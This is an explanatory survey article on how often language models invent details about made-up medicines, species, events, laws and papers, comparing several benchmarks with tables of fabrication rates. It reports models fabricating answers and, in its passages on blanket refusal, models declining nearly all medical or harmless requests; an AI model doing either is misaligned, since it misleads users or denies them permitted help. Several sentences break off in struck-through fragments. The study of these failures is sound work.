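# How often language models invent details about different kinds of made-up entity

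## What a fabrication rate measures

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting what comes next, based on the very large body of writing they were trained on. When a user asks about a medicine, company or battle that somebody made up, a model may reply that it has no information about it, or it may describe it in detail as if it were real. Researchers test for this with lists of made-up names, and have found that the result depends a good deal on what kind of thing the name seems to refer to. For example, a model can decline to describe most made-up medicines and still describe nearly every made-up bacterium.

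In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) made up the drug name "dimicillin" by joining a meaningless stem, "dimi-", to "-cillin", the ending of ampicillin and related antibiotics. When asked about dimicillin, language models described an antibiotic that treats bacterial infections. A model that abstained would reply that it has no record of a drug by that name, and might add that the ending suggests a penicillin. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for whether language models make things up, includes a reply of this kind about another made-up medicine, Fluster Dex Oil. The model answered that the name "doesn't match any widely recognized medicine or supplement", though it could be a regional brand or a recent product.

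Bang and colleagues also asked about a Hong Kong bookshop named Storyhouse, which does not exist either. In the answer they print, the model describes it as known for its unique collections of novels. An abstaining answer would state that the model has no information on a Hong Kong bookshop of that name, and might include a question about where the user came across it.

Dimicillin and Storyhouse are *invented entities*, named things that someone made up to test a model. An invented entity's *category* is the kind of thing the test presents it as, here a medicine for Dimicillin and a bookshop for Storyhouse. A *probe* is one test question that contains the name. *Fabrication* is an answer that describes the invented entity as if it existed, even if the details are true of something else. Mo and colleagues checked 70 answers that treated invented drugs as real, and in 31% of them they could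 trace every claim to some real drug. Those answers are still fabrications because the facts belong to a different medicine. *Abstention* is any answer in which the model calls the entity unknown or doubtful, asks for context, or otherwise declines to describe it.

The *fabrication rate* is then a simple proportion, which Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, a collection of more than 60,000 invented terms and names, define in effect as

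$$\text{fabrication rate} = \frac{\text{number of non-abstaining answers}}{\text{number of probes}}$$

If a model describes 50 out of 200 invented medicines, its fabrication rate for medicines is 25%. The rate is less precise when the sample is small. Some of Jung and Gonen's comparisons use 100 names per category. With a sample of that size and a true rate of 30%, chance alone can move the measured rate by about nine percentage points either way.

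This quantity has several names. Jung and Gonen call it the hallucination rate, and Bang and colleagues call it the false acceptance rate. But Bang and colleagues also use "hallucination rate" in another of their tests, a set of ordinary questions drawn from Wikipedia, to mean the share of wrong answers among the questions a model attempted. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, declined 83% of the Wikipedia questions and got 48% of the rest wrong, so its hallucination rate on that test is 48%, although it answered only about 8% of all the questions wrong.

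What counts as abstention is partly a matter of convention. Jung and Gonen include five kinds of reply: admitting ignorance, suggesting a misspelling, asking for context, guessing at a meaning from the parts of the name, and declining to give the requested detail without questioning whether the thing exists. The last kind is awkward to count as abstention because it could easily leave a user thinking that the thing is real. Bang and colleagues instead have a second language model judge whether the answer treats the thing as real. By that standard, a reply that offered general information about an invented Trixide-H Tablet and referred the user to a doctor counted as a fabrication, although the reply, as printed, contains no detail about the drug.

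This kind of fabrication rate describes a model working from its training alone. Jung and Gonen note that the commercial chatbots now often search the web before answering, and often abstain when they find nothing. They expect the problem to persist when a search for a rare name returns a few stray matches, in languages with less on the web than English, and in settings such as health care and national security where privacy or safety rules out a search.

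### Two ways to ask

"Is there anything called X?" is an *existence question*. "When was X founded?" is a *presupposing question* because it assumes that X exists. If X is made up, a model has to contradict the user to answer well. Jung and Gonen asked six openly available models both kinds of question. The average fabrication rate across the models was 16.2% for questions about whether the thing existed and 33.4% for questions about what it meant or referred to.

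For some models the gap is enormous. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, affirmed only 4% of invented technical terms in reply to existence questions (at its low reasoning setting). Asked where the same terms came from, it fabricated in 73% of its answers. So the model could class nearly all of these names as non-existent, and mostly failed to do so when the question already assumed otherwise. I̶t̶ ̶

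does not always go that way. Llama 3.1 8B affirmed 14% of the same terms when Jung and Gonen asked whether they existed, and fabricated a date for fewer than 1%. Part of that low figure may come from the scoring, since a reply that the term has no particular date of origin counts as abstention even if it leaves the term's existence standing.

This matters for comparisons between categories because people naturally ask different things about each one, such as when a company was founded, where a mineral was discovered or what a medicine treats. If a test uses the questions that suit each category, a difference in fabrication rates could come from the category, the questions or both.

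### Names from the user and names from the model

In all of these tests, the user supplies the false name. "Hallucination" often also refers to a different failure, in which the model introduces the false name itself. A familiar example is when a user asks for reading on a subject and the model lists a paper that doesn't exist.

The two failures cannot be measured on the same scale. When the name comes from the user, the tester puts a false name in every probe, and the rate can run from 0 to 100%. There is no fixed set of probes to divide by when the model supplies the name. Suppose a model answers each request with twenty references, one of them false. It has invented 5% of its references, but 100% of its answers contain an invention, and neither figure is comparable with a 25% fabrication rate for medicines. The number of false references also depends on how many references the user asks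 for and how many real papers exist on the subject. The tasks differ too, since one requires the model to reject a name someone else has supplied and the other requires it to refrain from making one up.

An answer can count as an abstention and still contain fabricated details. Jung and Gonen read 64 answers that counted as abstentions and found that 36% also made specific factual claims about related things. When they checked those claims, they found something false or non-existent in 11 of the 64 answers (17%). In one example, Qwen 3 8B, a model from Alibaba, was asked where the "Delta Air train crash" had happened. It replied that there did not appear to be a well-documented event of that name, then mentioned a Delta plane that a train derailment near Atlanta had supposedly grounded in 2017. The fabrication rate does not count such answers as fabrications, so it understates how much false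 material reaches the user.

### Why a test needs real names

A model can have a low fabrication rate because it can tell invented names from real ones, or because it declines questions on the subject whether or not the named thing exists, which is called *blanket refusal*. A test that uses only invented names gives the same result in both cases.

Gemma 2, a family of Google models from 2024, is the clearest case of a low fabrication rate that doesn't reflect knowledge. Bang and colleagues report a rate of exactly 0% on invented medicines for both versions they tested, compared with 70% and 78% on invented animals. The models declined to give information about any medicine, real or not, and Bang and colleagues entered the zeros by hand after checking a sample of the answers.

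Usually a model refuses only some questions, which is harder to spot. Llama-3.1-8B fabricated answers about Bang and colleagues' invented entities 13% of the time on average, compared with 42% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But Llama-3.1-8B also declined 83% of the ordinary Wikipedia questions, while GPT-4o declined 4%. Jung and Gonen similarly found that the three models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on common real ones, and they suggest that some of the good performance may reflect a general tendency to abstain.

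The remedy is to ask the same question about a *matched real name*, a real entity of the same category, and to look at the two results together. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, paired unanswerable questions with answerable controls in this spirit. GPT-4, as it stood in mid-2023, refused 65.1% of the unanswerable questions and 12.1% of the answerable ones, a gap of 53 points. The controls can reverse a ranking. The instruction-tuned Mistral-7B refused slightly more of the unanswerable questions than GPT-3.5 did (53.8% against 51.7%), but it also refused twice as many of the answerable ones, so its gap was smaller, at 36 points against 43. (These figures pool three tasks, including questions with false premises about real things, so they are not fabrication rates for invented names alone.)

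Including real names in a test also shows whether models wrongly reject them. Mo and colleagues tested drug names in groups of three: a real drug such as ampicillin, an invented one with the same ending (dimicillin), and a nonsense word with no drug ending (dimiglimto). Two models with specialist medical training, Meditron3-7B and HuatuoGPT, often treated all three as valid medications. A test of real drugs alone would have made them look well informed. Mo and colleagues also found that asking models to reason before answering reduced the number of invented drugs they accepted, but made them somewhat more likely to reject real ones. A test without real drugs would have shown only the improvement.

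The choice of real names as controls also matters, because almost any model would seem able to tell a name as famous as aspirin from an invented one. Jung and Gonen therefore drew two sets of real names, common ones that occur at least 500 times in a very large collection of text and rare ones that occur no more than 15 times. The rare set is probably the fairer comparison, since a model has had little chance to learn those names either. Even then, subtracting one refusal rate from another is a crude summary. Signal-detection theory offers formulas that measure a model's ability to distinguish real and invented names separately from its general readiness to answer.

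### Does the category itself matter?

In Bang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o described 91% of invented bacteria and 22% of invented medicines. Without matched real names for comparison, we can't conclude that the model is four times as easily fooled by invented bacteria. Comparisons with the invented businesses have a further problem. Bang and colleagues made the medicine and bacteria names by mixing words from real names, but got the business names by asking language models for creative suggestions. A difference in rates between bacteria and businesses could therefore come from the category or from how the names were made.

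The question, then, is whether the category itself changes the fabrication rate once everything else is equal: the same model, the same form of question, names made in the same way, the same scoring, and the same treatment of matched real names. I̶f̶ ̶

a difference survives all that, it still needs a cause, and there are four candidate explanations for the differences that researchers have measured so far.

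Models are trained on far more text about some categories than others, which might make it easier for them to spot a false name or might give them more material for inventing details about it. Names and descriptions in some categories follow a set pattern, such as a drug ending or "Battle of" plus a place, so a model can build a plausible answer from the form of the name alone. Differences in fabrication rates between categories may be artifacts of how researchers made and scored the probes. Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model responds to users, may also have made models more cautious about subjects such as medicine than about bookshops or beetles.

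## Tests that cover several categories at once

Three collections of invented names cover enough categories for a comparison within the same model. Liu and colleagues released UnknownBench in 2023, Bang and colleagues released HalluLens in April 2025, and Jung and Gonen released PhantomBench in June 2026. Their categories only partly overlap. The table lists how many invented names each has for people, papers, medicines, businesses, species, laws and events.

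| Category | UnknownBench | HalluLens | PhantomBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | none | none | none |
| Papers | none | none | none |
| Medicines | about 350 | 2,000 | 302 one-word medical names, some of them drug-like |
| Businesses | none | 900 | none |
| Species | about 350 animals | 2,000 each of animals, plants and bacteria | none |
| Laws | none | none | 725 legal terms, no statutes |
| Events | none | 900 | 25,069, in eleven groups |

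These tests don't cover invented people or papers. Jung and Gonen removed names that probably belonged to people, to avoid privacy problems, and the closest they come to a paper is an invented conference or book. Their legal names are terms such as "reversion nullius", not made-up acts of parliament or court cases. Medicines are the only category that appears in all three collections.

### UnknownBench

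Liu and colleagues took their invented names from an online fantasy name generator. They made about 350 each for animals, foods, medicines and sports, about 200 for countries, and about 500 nonsense words with no particular category. They wrote ten to fifteen questions for each category and put the names into them, which gave 2,078 questions. Nearly all of these presuppose that the thing exists. For example, a model might have to give the capital of an invented country, the predators of an invented animal, or the right response to an overdose of an invented medicine.

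They also put real names into the same questions, which gave 2,072 controls. In principle, this design is well suited to comparing categories, because each has its own matched real names.

The published results don't use the controls this way. They pool refusal rates across all three of the collection's tasks, and invented-name questions make up only 31% of the 6,616 unanswerable questions, so the results don't include fabrication rates by category. The data are public, so anyone could run the comparison on a current model.

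The paper gives a handful of answers from 2023 models. ChatGPT identified an invented animal, the Arachuito, as the Brazilian wandering spider and gave it a lifespan of one to two years. Claude 2 listed water, sugar, iron powder and soybean powder as the main ingredients of "Iron Soy Jelly". Vicuna-13B, an early open model, was asked to name the predators of an invented animal called Ruksoup and replied that humans hunt it for its meat because it is a popular food. The "soup" in the name may have influenced that answer. These examples show that models can make up details about both invented animals and invented foods, but not which of the two categories leads to fabrication more often.

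### HalluLens

The first usable rates by category come from Bang and colleagues, who used two groups of names. For the first group, they recombined words from real names to make 2,000 new names each for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. A typical example is the animal "Penapis lusitanica". The real species names came from a public database of more than 145,000 taxonomic records, and the real medicine names came from a list of about 250,000 products. They checked each new name against the same source to make sure it wasn't a real entry.

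For the second group, language models generated names of businesses, events and products. The businesses were of six types, such as restaurants and bars, in 90 cities. The events were of six types, including natural disasters and scientific discoveries, in 90 countries. The products were of 25 types, such as headphones. After a web search to confirm that the names were unused, 1,950 remained. In both groups, each question specified what kind of thing the name was supposed to be, for example by asking the model to describe "the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand", and was worded as if the thing existed.

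The table gives fabrication rates in percent for all 13 models. The last column combines businesses, events and products because Bang and colleagues don't report them separately.

| Model | Medicines | Animals | Plants | Bacteria | Businesses, events, products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 11 | 29 | 35 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19 | 42 | 45 | 58 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 9 | 11 | 14 | 12 | 2 |
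| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 68 | 74 | 84 | 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 90 | 93 | 99 | 97 | 78 |
| Mistral Nemo | 96 | 74 | 96 | 98 | 76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 70 | 77 | 88 | 21 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 | 78 | 76 | 90 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38 | 45 | 90 | 85 | 34 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 21 | 19 | 71 | 81 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 28 | 59 | 93 | 97 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 11 | 62 | 76 | 94 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 68 | 82 | 91 | 19 |
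| Average | 29 | 54 | 71 | 78 | 24 |

All 13 models fabricated more often about the recombined names than about the brainstormed ones. GPT-4o's rates were 65.9% and 18.7%, and the averages across all models were 58% and 24%. The paper's commentary describes the difference the other way round, which clearly contradicts the figures.

Most of this gap comes from the living things. Without the two Gemma models, which refuse medical questions of any kind, the average rate for invented medicines is 34%, not far above the 25% for the brainstormed names of businesses, events and products. Two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet, fabricated slightly less about medicines than about the brainstormed names. For GPT-4o the two rates are within about three points of each other, while its average for animals, plants and bacteria is 81%. The organisms also differ from the businesses, events and products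 in how their names were made, but Bang and colleagues made the medicine names in the same way as the organism names.

The order of the four recombined categories is fairly stable across models. Medicines have the lowest rate in 11 of the 13 models (9 of 11 without Gemma), and animals have the lowest in the other two. Bacteria have the highest rate in ten models, and plants have the highest in the other three. With 2,000 names per category, chance moves a measured rate by about two points, so nearly all of these differences are too big to be noise.

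The size of the gap between medicines and bacteria varies enormously, though. It is 83 points for Claude 3 Sonnet and 70 for GPT-4o, but only 2 or 3 for Mistral Nemo and Llama 3.1 405B. Mistral Nemo describes nearly everything, so there is hardly any room for bacteria to come out higher than medicines. Llama 3.1 405B is at the other end, with rates between 9% and 14% for all four categories. I̶t̶ ̶

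The model also declined 57% of Bang and colleagues' Wikipedia questions, so its low rate of inventing details may be partly due to a general tendency to decline questions.

Two Meta models of the same size illustrate how much that reluctance matters. Llama 3.1 70B declined 52% of the Wikipedia questions, while its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, declined 20%. The newer model also answered more of them correctly (40% against 30%). But its fabrication rate rose in every category, by 23 points for medicines, 26 for animals, 29 for plants, 26 for bacteria and 7 for the brainstormed names. The order of the categories hardly changed. It looks as if Meta made the model more willing to answer in general, though this isn't proof, since the two versions may differ in other ways too.

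The scoring treats all fabrications alike, however confidently the model states them. Bang and colleagues noticed that the Claude models often hedged even when they accepted an invented species. One described "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then added that this was about all it could confidently provide. That counts as fabrication, but it's less misleading than a long, detailed description would be. Claude 3 Haiku's 93% on plants and 97% on bacteria probably include many answers like this.

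### PhantomBench

Jung and Gonen covered many more categories, but they tested only six models on their full collection of 62,411 names. All six are small and openly available, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The names fall into 17 categories, five of technical terms and twelve of events, works and places. Jung and Gonen made new names by recombining pieces of real ones, for example "Octave of Florian" for a holiday, "Dock Hill miners' strike" for a social issue and "hemophilia lymphoma" for a disease. The largest category, a set of long medical expressions, holds 45% of the names, while natural disasters have only 300. Their averages give each category the same weight, so the medical expressions don't dominate the results.

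The next table gives the fabrication rates, in percent, for questions about what a name meant or referred to. Jung and Gonen also asked about existence, dates and places, and the rates depend on the question. The meaning questions are the easiest to compare across categories because nearly anything can have a meaning. The rows run from the highest average to the lowest.

| Category | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Average |
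|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 38 | 69 | 23 | 18 | 47 | 87 | 47 |
| Festivals | 5 | 79 | 21 | 33 | 20 | 95 | 42 |
| Legal terms | 34 | 55 | 14 | 17 | 38 | 88 | 41 |
| Medical expressions | 25 | 56 | 13 | 11 | 30 | 87 | 37 |
| Sport events | 10 | 54 | 18 | 21 | 34 | 84 | 37 |
| Scientific terms | 27 | 54 | 9 | 10 | 26 | 91 | 36 |
| Social issues | 21 | 55 | 16 | 15 | 16 | 82 | 34 |
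| Historical events | 10 | 45 | 9 | 14 | 30 | 90 | 33 |
| Natural disasters | 11 | 45 | 11 | 17 | 29 | 82 | 33 |
| Accidents | 12 | 44 | 9 | 11 | 33 | 84 | 32 |
| Holidays | 5 | 53 | 4 | 11 | 23 | 94 | 32 |
| Conferences | 6 | 57 | 10 | 16 | 9 | 89 | 31 |
| Competitions | 8 | 45 | 8 | 13 | 20 | 84 | 30 |
| Creative works and places | 6 | 41 | 5 | 3 | 27 | 94 | 29 |
| Shows and exhibitions | 3 | 46 | 5 | 13 | 5 | 95 | 28 |
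| Elections | 7 | 36 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 73 | 25 |
| One-word medical names | 8 | 24 | 5 | 6 | 17 | 73 | 22 |
| Average | 14 | 51 | 11 | 14 | 25 | 87 | 33 |

Averaged across models, the categories range from 22% for one-word invented medical names, such as "Clutterine" and "Convulorrhea", to 47% for invented diseases, such as "myelopathy carcinomas". A single "medicine" category would therefore average together the two rows of the table that differ most.

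The models also rank the categories very differently, which the averages don't show. Llama 3.1 8B described 4.6% of the invented festivals and 38.2% of the invented diseases, while Mistral 7B described 78.6% of the festivals and 69.4% of the diseases. The collection has 920 festivals and 1,626 diseases, enough to rule out chance as the reason for the difference in order. Every model has its highest rate in one of these two categories, diseases for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and festivals for Mistral 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

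Rank correlation roughly measures how closely two models agree on the order of all 17 categories. It is 1 if the orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. Calculated from the unrounded rates, it is 0.65 between Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which come from different developers, but only 0.03 between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B, two generations of the same family. It is -0.37 between Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, though with 17 categories a value of that size could easily arise by chance. Shows and exhibitions contribute a good deal to the disagreement, because they have the lowest rate of any category in both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B and almost the highest in Gemma 3 12B.

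The order of Gemma 3 12B's categories may not show much about which kinds of entity it treats as plausible. Its rates all lie between 73% and 95%, so the order depends on the few names it declined to describe. The reversal between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B doesn't have this problem.

Jung and Gonen also tested models of different sizes on a smaller selection of about 1,000 technical terms and 1,200 names of events, works and places. The selection allows a comparison of these two broad groups, but not of single categories. On the meaning questions, both sizes of Llama 3 fabricated more about the terms. The 8-billion-parameter version had rates of 26% for terms and 8% for the other names, and the 70-billion version had 51% and 24%. All five sizes of Qwen 3 fabricated more about the other names, from the smallest model (23% for terms, 31% for the other names) to the largest (14% and 24%).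 In both families, size changed how much the models fabricated but not which group they fabricated about more. The order probably depends on something that models of one generation share, such as their training data or post-training. It can differ between generations, since Qwen 2.5 7B fabricated slightly more about the terms (11% against 8%).

### Models against categories

Average rates in PhantomBench vary much more between models, from 11% to 87%, than between categories, from 22% to 47%. Gemma 3 12B has the highest rate in all 17 categories and Mistral 7B the second highest, but the order of the categories changes from model to model.

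We can be more precise by splitting each rate into parts. Write $r_{mc}$ for the fabrication rate of model $m$ on category $c$:

$$r_{mc} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_c + \gamma_{mc}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the model's average minus $\mu$, and $\beta_c$ is the category's average minus $\mu$. The term $\gamma_{mc}$ is what remains, such as the unusually low rate of Llama 3.1 8B on festivals. Squaring each part's deviations and adding them up gives its share of the total variation.

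In the PhantomBench table, differences between models account for 90% of the variation, differences between categories for 4%, and the remainder for 5%. Gemma 3 12B is an outlier that inflates the first figure. Without it, the shares are 71%, 15% and 14%. With or without it, category differences shared across models account for about as much variation as those specific to individual models.

The category matters more in HalluLens. For medicines, animals, plants and bacteria, and without the two Gemma models, differences between models account for 60% of the variation, differences between categories for 26%, and the remainder for 14%. This fits the more stable order in that test. I wouldn't̶ ̶

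These shares apply to the models and categories in each test and would change with a different selection. HalluLens has only four categories in this comparison, and two of them, medicines and bacteria, happen to have very different results.

The category can still matter to someone who uses a single model, even if its share is small. In 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet had an 11% chance of fabricating details about an invented medicine and a 94% chance for an invented bacterium. The shares do rule out a ranking of categories that holds for every model. The ranking of models also changes with the category, but only mildly. Based on the rank correlation that Bang and colleagues report, 62 of the 78 possible pairs of models in HalluLens come in the same order on the recombined names as on the brainstormed ones.

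The test itself is a third source of variation. Four models appear in both HalluLens and PhantomBench, and the invented medicines in HalluLens are roughly comparable with the one-word medical names in PhantomBench. Mistral 7B fabricated details for about 90% of the medicines and 24% of the medical names, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 38% and 5%. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B had lower rates for the medicines, at 4% against 8% and 0% against 17%. The comparison is loose, because the one-word names include conditions as well as drugs, and HalluLens told the model that the name was a medicine while PhantomBench only asked what it meant. Still, Mistral 7B's gap of 66 points is as large as most of the gaps between categories. It would therefore be a mistake to draw any conclusion from the difference between one test's rate for medicines and the other's rate for festivals.

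None of the three tests fully separates the effect of the category from a model's general willingness to answer. Liu and colleagues include matched real names in each category but don't give separate rates for each one. Bang and colleagues give those rates but didn't include matched real names. Jung and Gonen also asked their models about real names but report those results only as averages over the categories.

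### Newer models and web search

All of these rates by category come from models that are now old. Jung and Gonen report rates only for the two broad groups for the most capable models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro affirmed the existence of 3% of the invented terms and 29% of the invented events, works and places. When the question was about meaning, the rates were 35% for terms and 29% for the other group, so which group had the higher rate depended on the question.

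Nobody appears to have published a breakdown by category for the leading models of late 2026. Figures for single categories and for totals suggest that the differences between models have not shrunk. Helmholtz HZI's *Score Calculation*, an undated page from a German research centre for infectious disease, describes a test of 57 models on 200 invented species names. The leading models gave moderately or extensively fabricated answers to at most 0.5% of the questions, and the weakest to about 65%. If limited answers also count, the range is 0.5% to 92%. In HalluLens, GPT-4o described invented names of the same general kind between 68% and 91% of the time. If a model's rate on species is now below 1%, most of the gap between its rates on species and medicines has closed, unless its rate on medicines has risen.

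A model can have a low rate of invention because it refuses indiscriminately. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, includes a new run of HalluLens with a different judge. In the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, abstention on invented entities more than tripled. But on a set of mostly harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the same model's refusals rose from 3.6% after the first stage of post-training to 81.5% at the end. The developers point out that some of those requests deserve refusal, so 81.5% overstates the problem. They also found no improvement in short factual answers about real entities. The model may well have learned to decline more often without getting better at recognising invented names, and the total for all invented entities isn't enough to tell whether it did.

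The evidence on web search is thin. Jung and Gonen give no rates for the chatbots that they saw abstain after a search, and no breakdown by category with search switched on seems to exist. What has been̶ ̶

The available measurements concern other kinds of fabrication, in which the model supplies the false material itself.

The HalluHard test has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-up questions. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate with search was 38.2%. These are overall rates for demanding conversations, and a search should resolve a question about a single invented name much more easily.

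The other measurement involves much newer models and a much narrower task. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, counts how often models cite sections of law that don't exist. Working from memory alone, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2%. Invented citations were usually to a law that doesn't exist rather than to a missing section of a real one. With a search tool available, all 13 proprietary models were at or near zero. The rate depended on whether the model used the tool.

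That last finding could affect how the categories compare, because a chatbot doesn't necessarily search for every name and may be less likely to do so when the name looks familiar. It might answer from memory about an invented drug with a standard ending, but search for a strange-sounding festival and reply honestly. Search would then reduce fabrication more in some categories than in others, and the order of the categories could change again. This would be easy to test by giving one chatbot the same names with search off, with search optional and with search compulsory.

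## Tests of a single category: people, companies, papers, laws and diseases

The three collections contain no invented people, papers or statutes, and each question gives one name with little context. Researchers who study a single subject have run tests closer to some of these cases, for example by hiding a made-up disease in a patient's notes or attaching a made-up reference to a true statement. But these researchers count very different things as failures, and only the medical tests come close to measuring a fabrication rate.

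### Medicine

People who ask a chatbot about a patient usually describe the whole case rather than ask about a single unfamiliar word. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) created 300 descriptions of simulated patients, which physicians checked. Each description included one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives the examples of a "serum neurostatin" test, a "cardiac spiral sign" and "Helkand Disease". The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail.

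The researchers ran six models under three settings and collected 300 answers per model and setting, or 5,400 in total. With default settings, the models elaborated on the invented detail in 66% of answers on average. A prompt designed to reduce hallucinations lowered the average to 44%. GPT-4o had the lowest rates, at 53% without the prompt and 23% with it. With 300 answers, each rate has a margin of error of about six points either way, so GPT-4o's 30-point fall is much larger than chance would explain.

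In the third setting, the researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most probable next word instead of sampling. This did not significantly improve the results, so the elaborations were mostly the models' most probable answers rather than chance results of sampling. Omar and colleagues also wrote short and long versions of the descriptions with the same medical content, and the odds of a hallucination were slightly higher for the short ones.

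Summaries of these results can mislead. MedCity News (2025) reported that the models, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1, accepted the fictional terms "without question", but about a third of the answers under default settings did not elaborate on them. The paper's abstract gives a range of 50% to 82% "across models and prompting methods". That range can't include results from the cautionary prompt, because GPT-4o's rate with that prompt was 23%.

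HalluLens also tested GPT-4o, which described 22% of invented medicines. Its 53% rate on clinical details is more than twice as high, which could have several causes. A question about a medicine focuses on the name, while a case description surrounds the invented item with real symptoms and a request for help with the patient, so the model may never check whether the item exists. Laboratory tests and physical signs may also be harder to recognise as false than medicines. Omar and colleagues' headline rates pool the three kinds of detail, so they don't separate these possibilities.

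The cautionary prompt lowered GPT-4o's rate by more than the 25 points that separate the highest and lowest category averages in PhantomBench. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a statement from the researchers' own institution, presents the prompt as a practical way to reduce the risk. It may well be, but every description in the test contained an invented detail, so the results don't show whether the prompt also made models doubt rare but genuine diseases.

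Henry, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Drug or Pokémon?*, studied whether models could recognise fabricated medications. According to Mo and colleagues, the models sometimes mistook Pokémon names in medication lists for real drugs. This failure is slightly different from describing dimicillin. Pokémon are creatures in a Japanese series of games, and many of them appear often in models' training data. A model can therefore reject the name by identifying it as something other than a drug, without having to detect that the name is unfamiliar. When a model fails, the context has overridden what it learned in training. A medication list is a strong context because it implies that every item is a medicine.

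Chatbots can also describe an invented disease because someone has published a description of it. The KevinMD opinion article *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (2026) describes bixonimania, a disease that Thunstrom and colleagues made up and presented in a fake paper in March 2024. The paper thanked a professor at "The Starfleet Academy" for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise. Four weeks later, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT also treated it as real.

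Copilot had probably found the paper through a web search, because four weeks is very little time for a new paper to enter a model's training data. If so, it was repeating a bad source, and search made the answer worse. An ordinary invented name doesn't carry this risk, because a search for it finds nothing. Four chatbots accepted bixonimania, which shows that the error can happen. But a test of one disease can't give a rate to compare with the 66% for invented clinical details.

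Another medical test, by Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), used an invented organ called the "Glianorex". They generated textbooks about it and wrote multiple-choice questions based on them, to find out whether exam-style tests reward pattern recognition instead of medical knowledge. A model can pick the most likely option without accepting that the organ exists, so a high score is evidence of good exam technique and can't be used as a fabrication rate.

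### Laws and court cases

The best-known study of legal errors, *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), is about real cases. Matthew Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 specific questions about American federal cases, such as which judge wrote the opinion. Error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on cases from the district courts, the lowest level of the federal system.

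Some of Dahl and colleagues' questions contained a false premise, such as asking why a judge had dissented when that judge had not, or in what year a court had overruled a case that was still good law. These resemble presupposing questions about invented entities, but the cases are real, so a model can't answer correctly just by detecting that a name is unknown. For the first question, it needs information about who dissented. The differences between courts also concern what models have learned about real cases, and an invented Supreme Court case might even be more convincing than an invented district court case.

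A test of invented court cases would be hard to build. Most American case names consist of two parties' names, so almost any pair of surnames with "v." between them looks plausible, and many pairs will match a real case in some lower court. The tester would have to search court records thoroughly before treating a name as false. Invented statutes are easier to test, because the tester can check a complete list of the laws in force.

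NitiBench+ used that advantage for Thai law, but it counts the false sections that models introduce in their answers, not how they respond when a user asks about one. The closest figure to a fabrication rate for invented laws is still the 41% average for legal terms in PhantomBench.

### Papers

The obvious test for papers is to give a model the title and authors of a nonexistent paper and ask for a summary. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) ran a related but different test in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, attaching fabricated references to factual claims and measuring whether the model still judged the claims correctly.

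The researchers took 110,282 true and false claims from four existing datasets covering general knowledge, science, medicine and law. They presented each claim once with a real reference and once with a fabricated one, making 220,564 prompts, and also without a reference as a baseline. The references gave an author's name, a journal or other venue, and a year, often in a phrase such as "According to" at the start of the claim. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, was given the correct label for each claim and scored the answers. Its scores agreed well with human annotators' on a sample of 1,500 answers.

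The next table gives the error rates in percent for all seven models. Khurana and colleagues are most interested in the middle column, because a model that gets a true claim wrong has usually denied a fact.

| Model | True claim, no reference | True claim, fabricated reference | False claim, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 | 24 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 44 | 40 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 36 | 41 | 22 |
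| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 47 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18 | 37 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13 | 23 | 11 |

A fabricated reference increased errors on true claims in every model, by 3 to 22 points according to Khurana and colleagues. They also say every model did worst in this condition, but their own figures show that Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek V3.2 made more errors on false claims with no reference.

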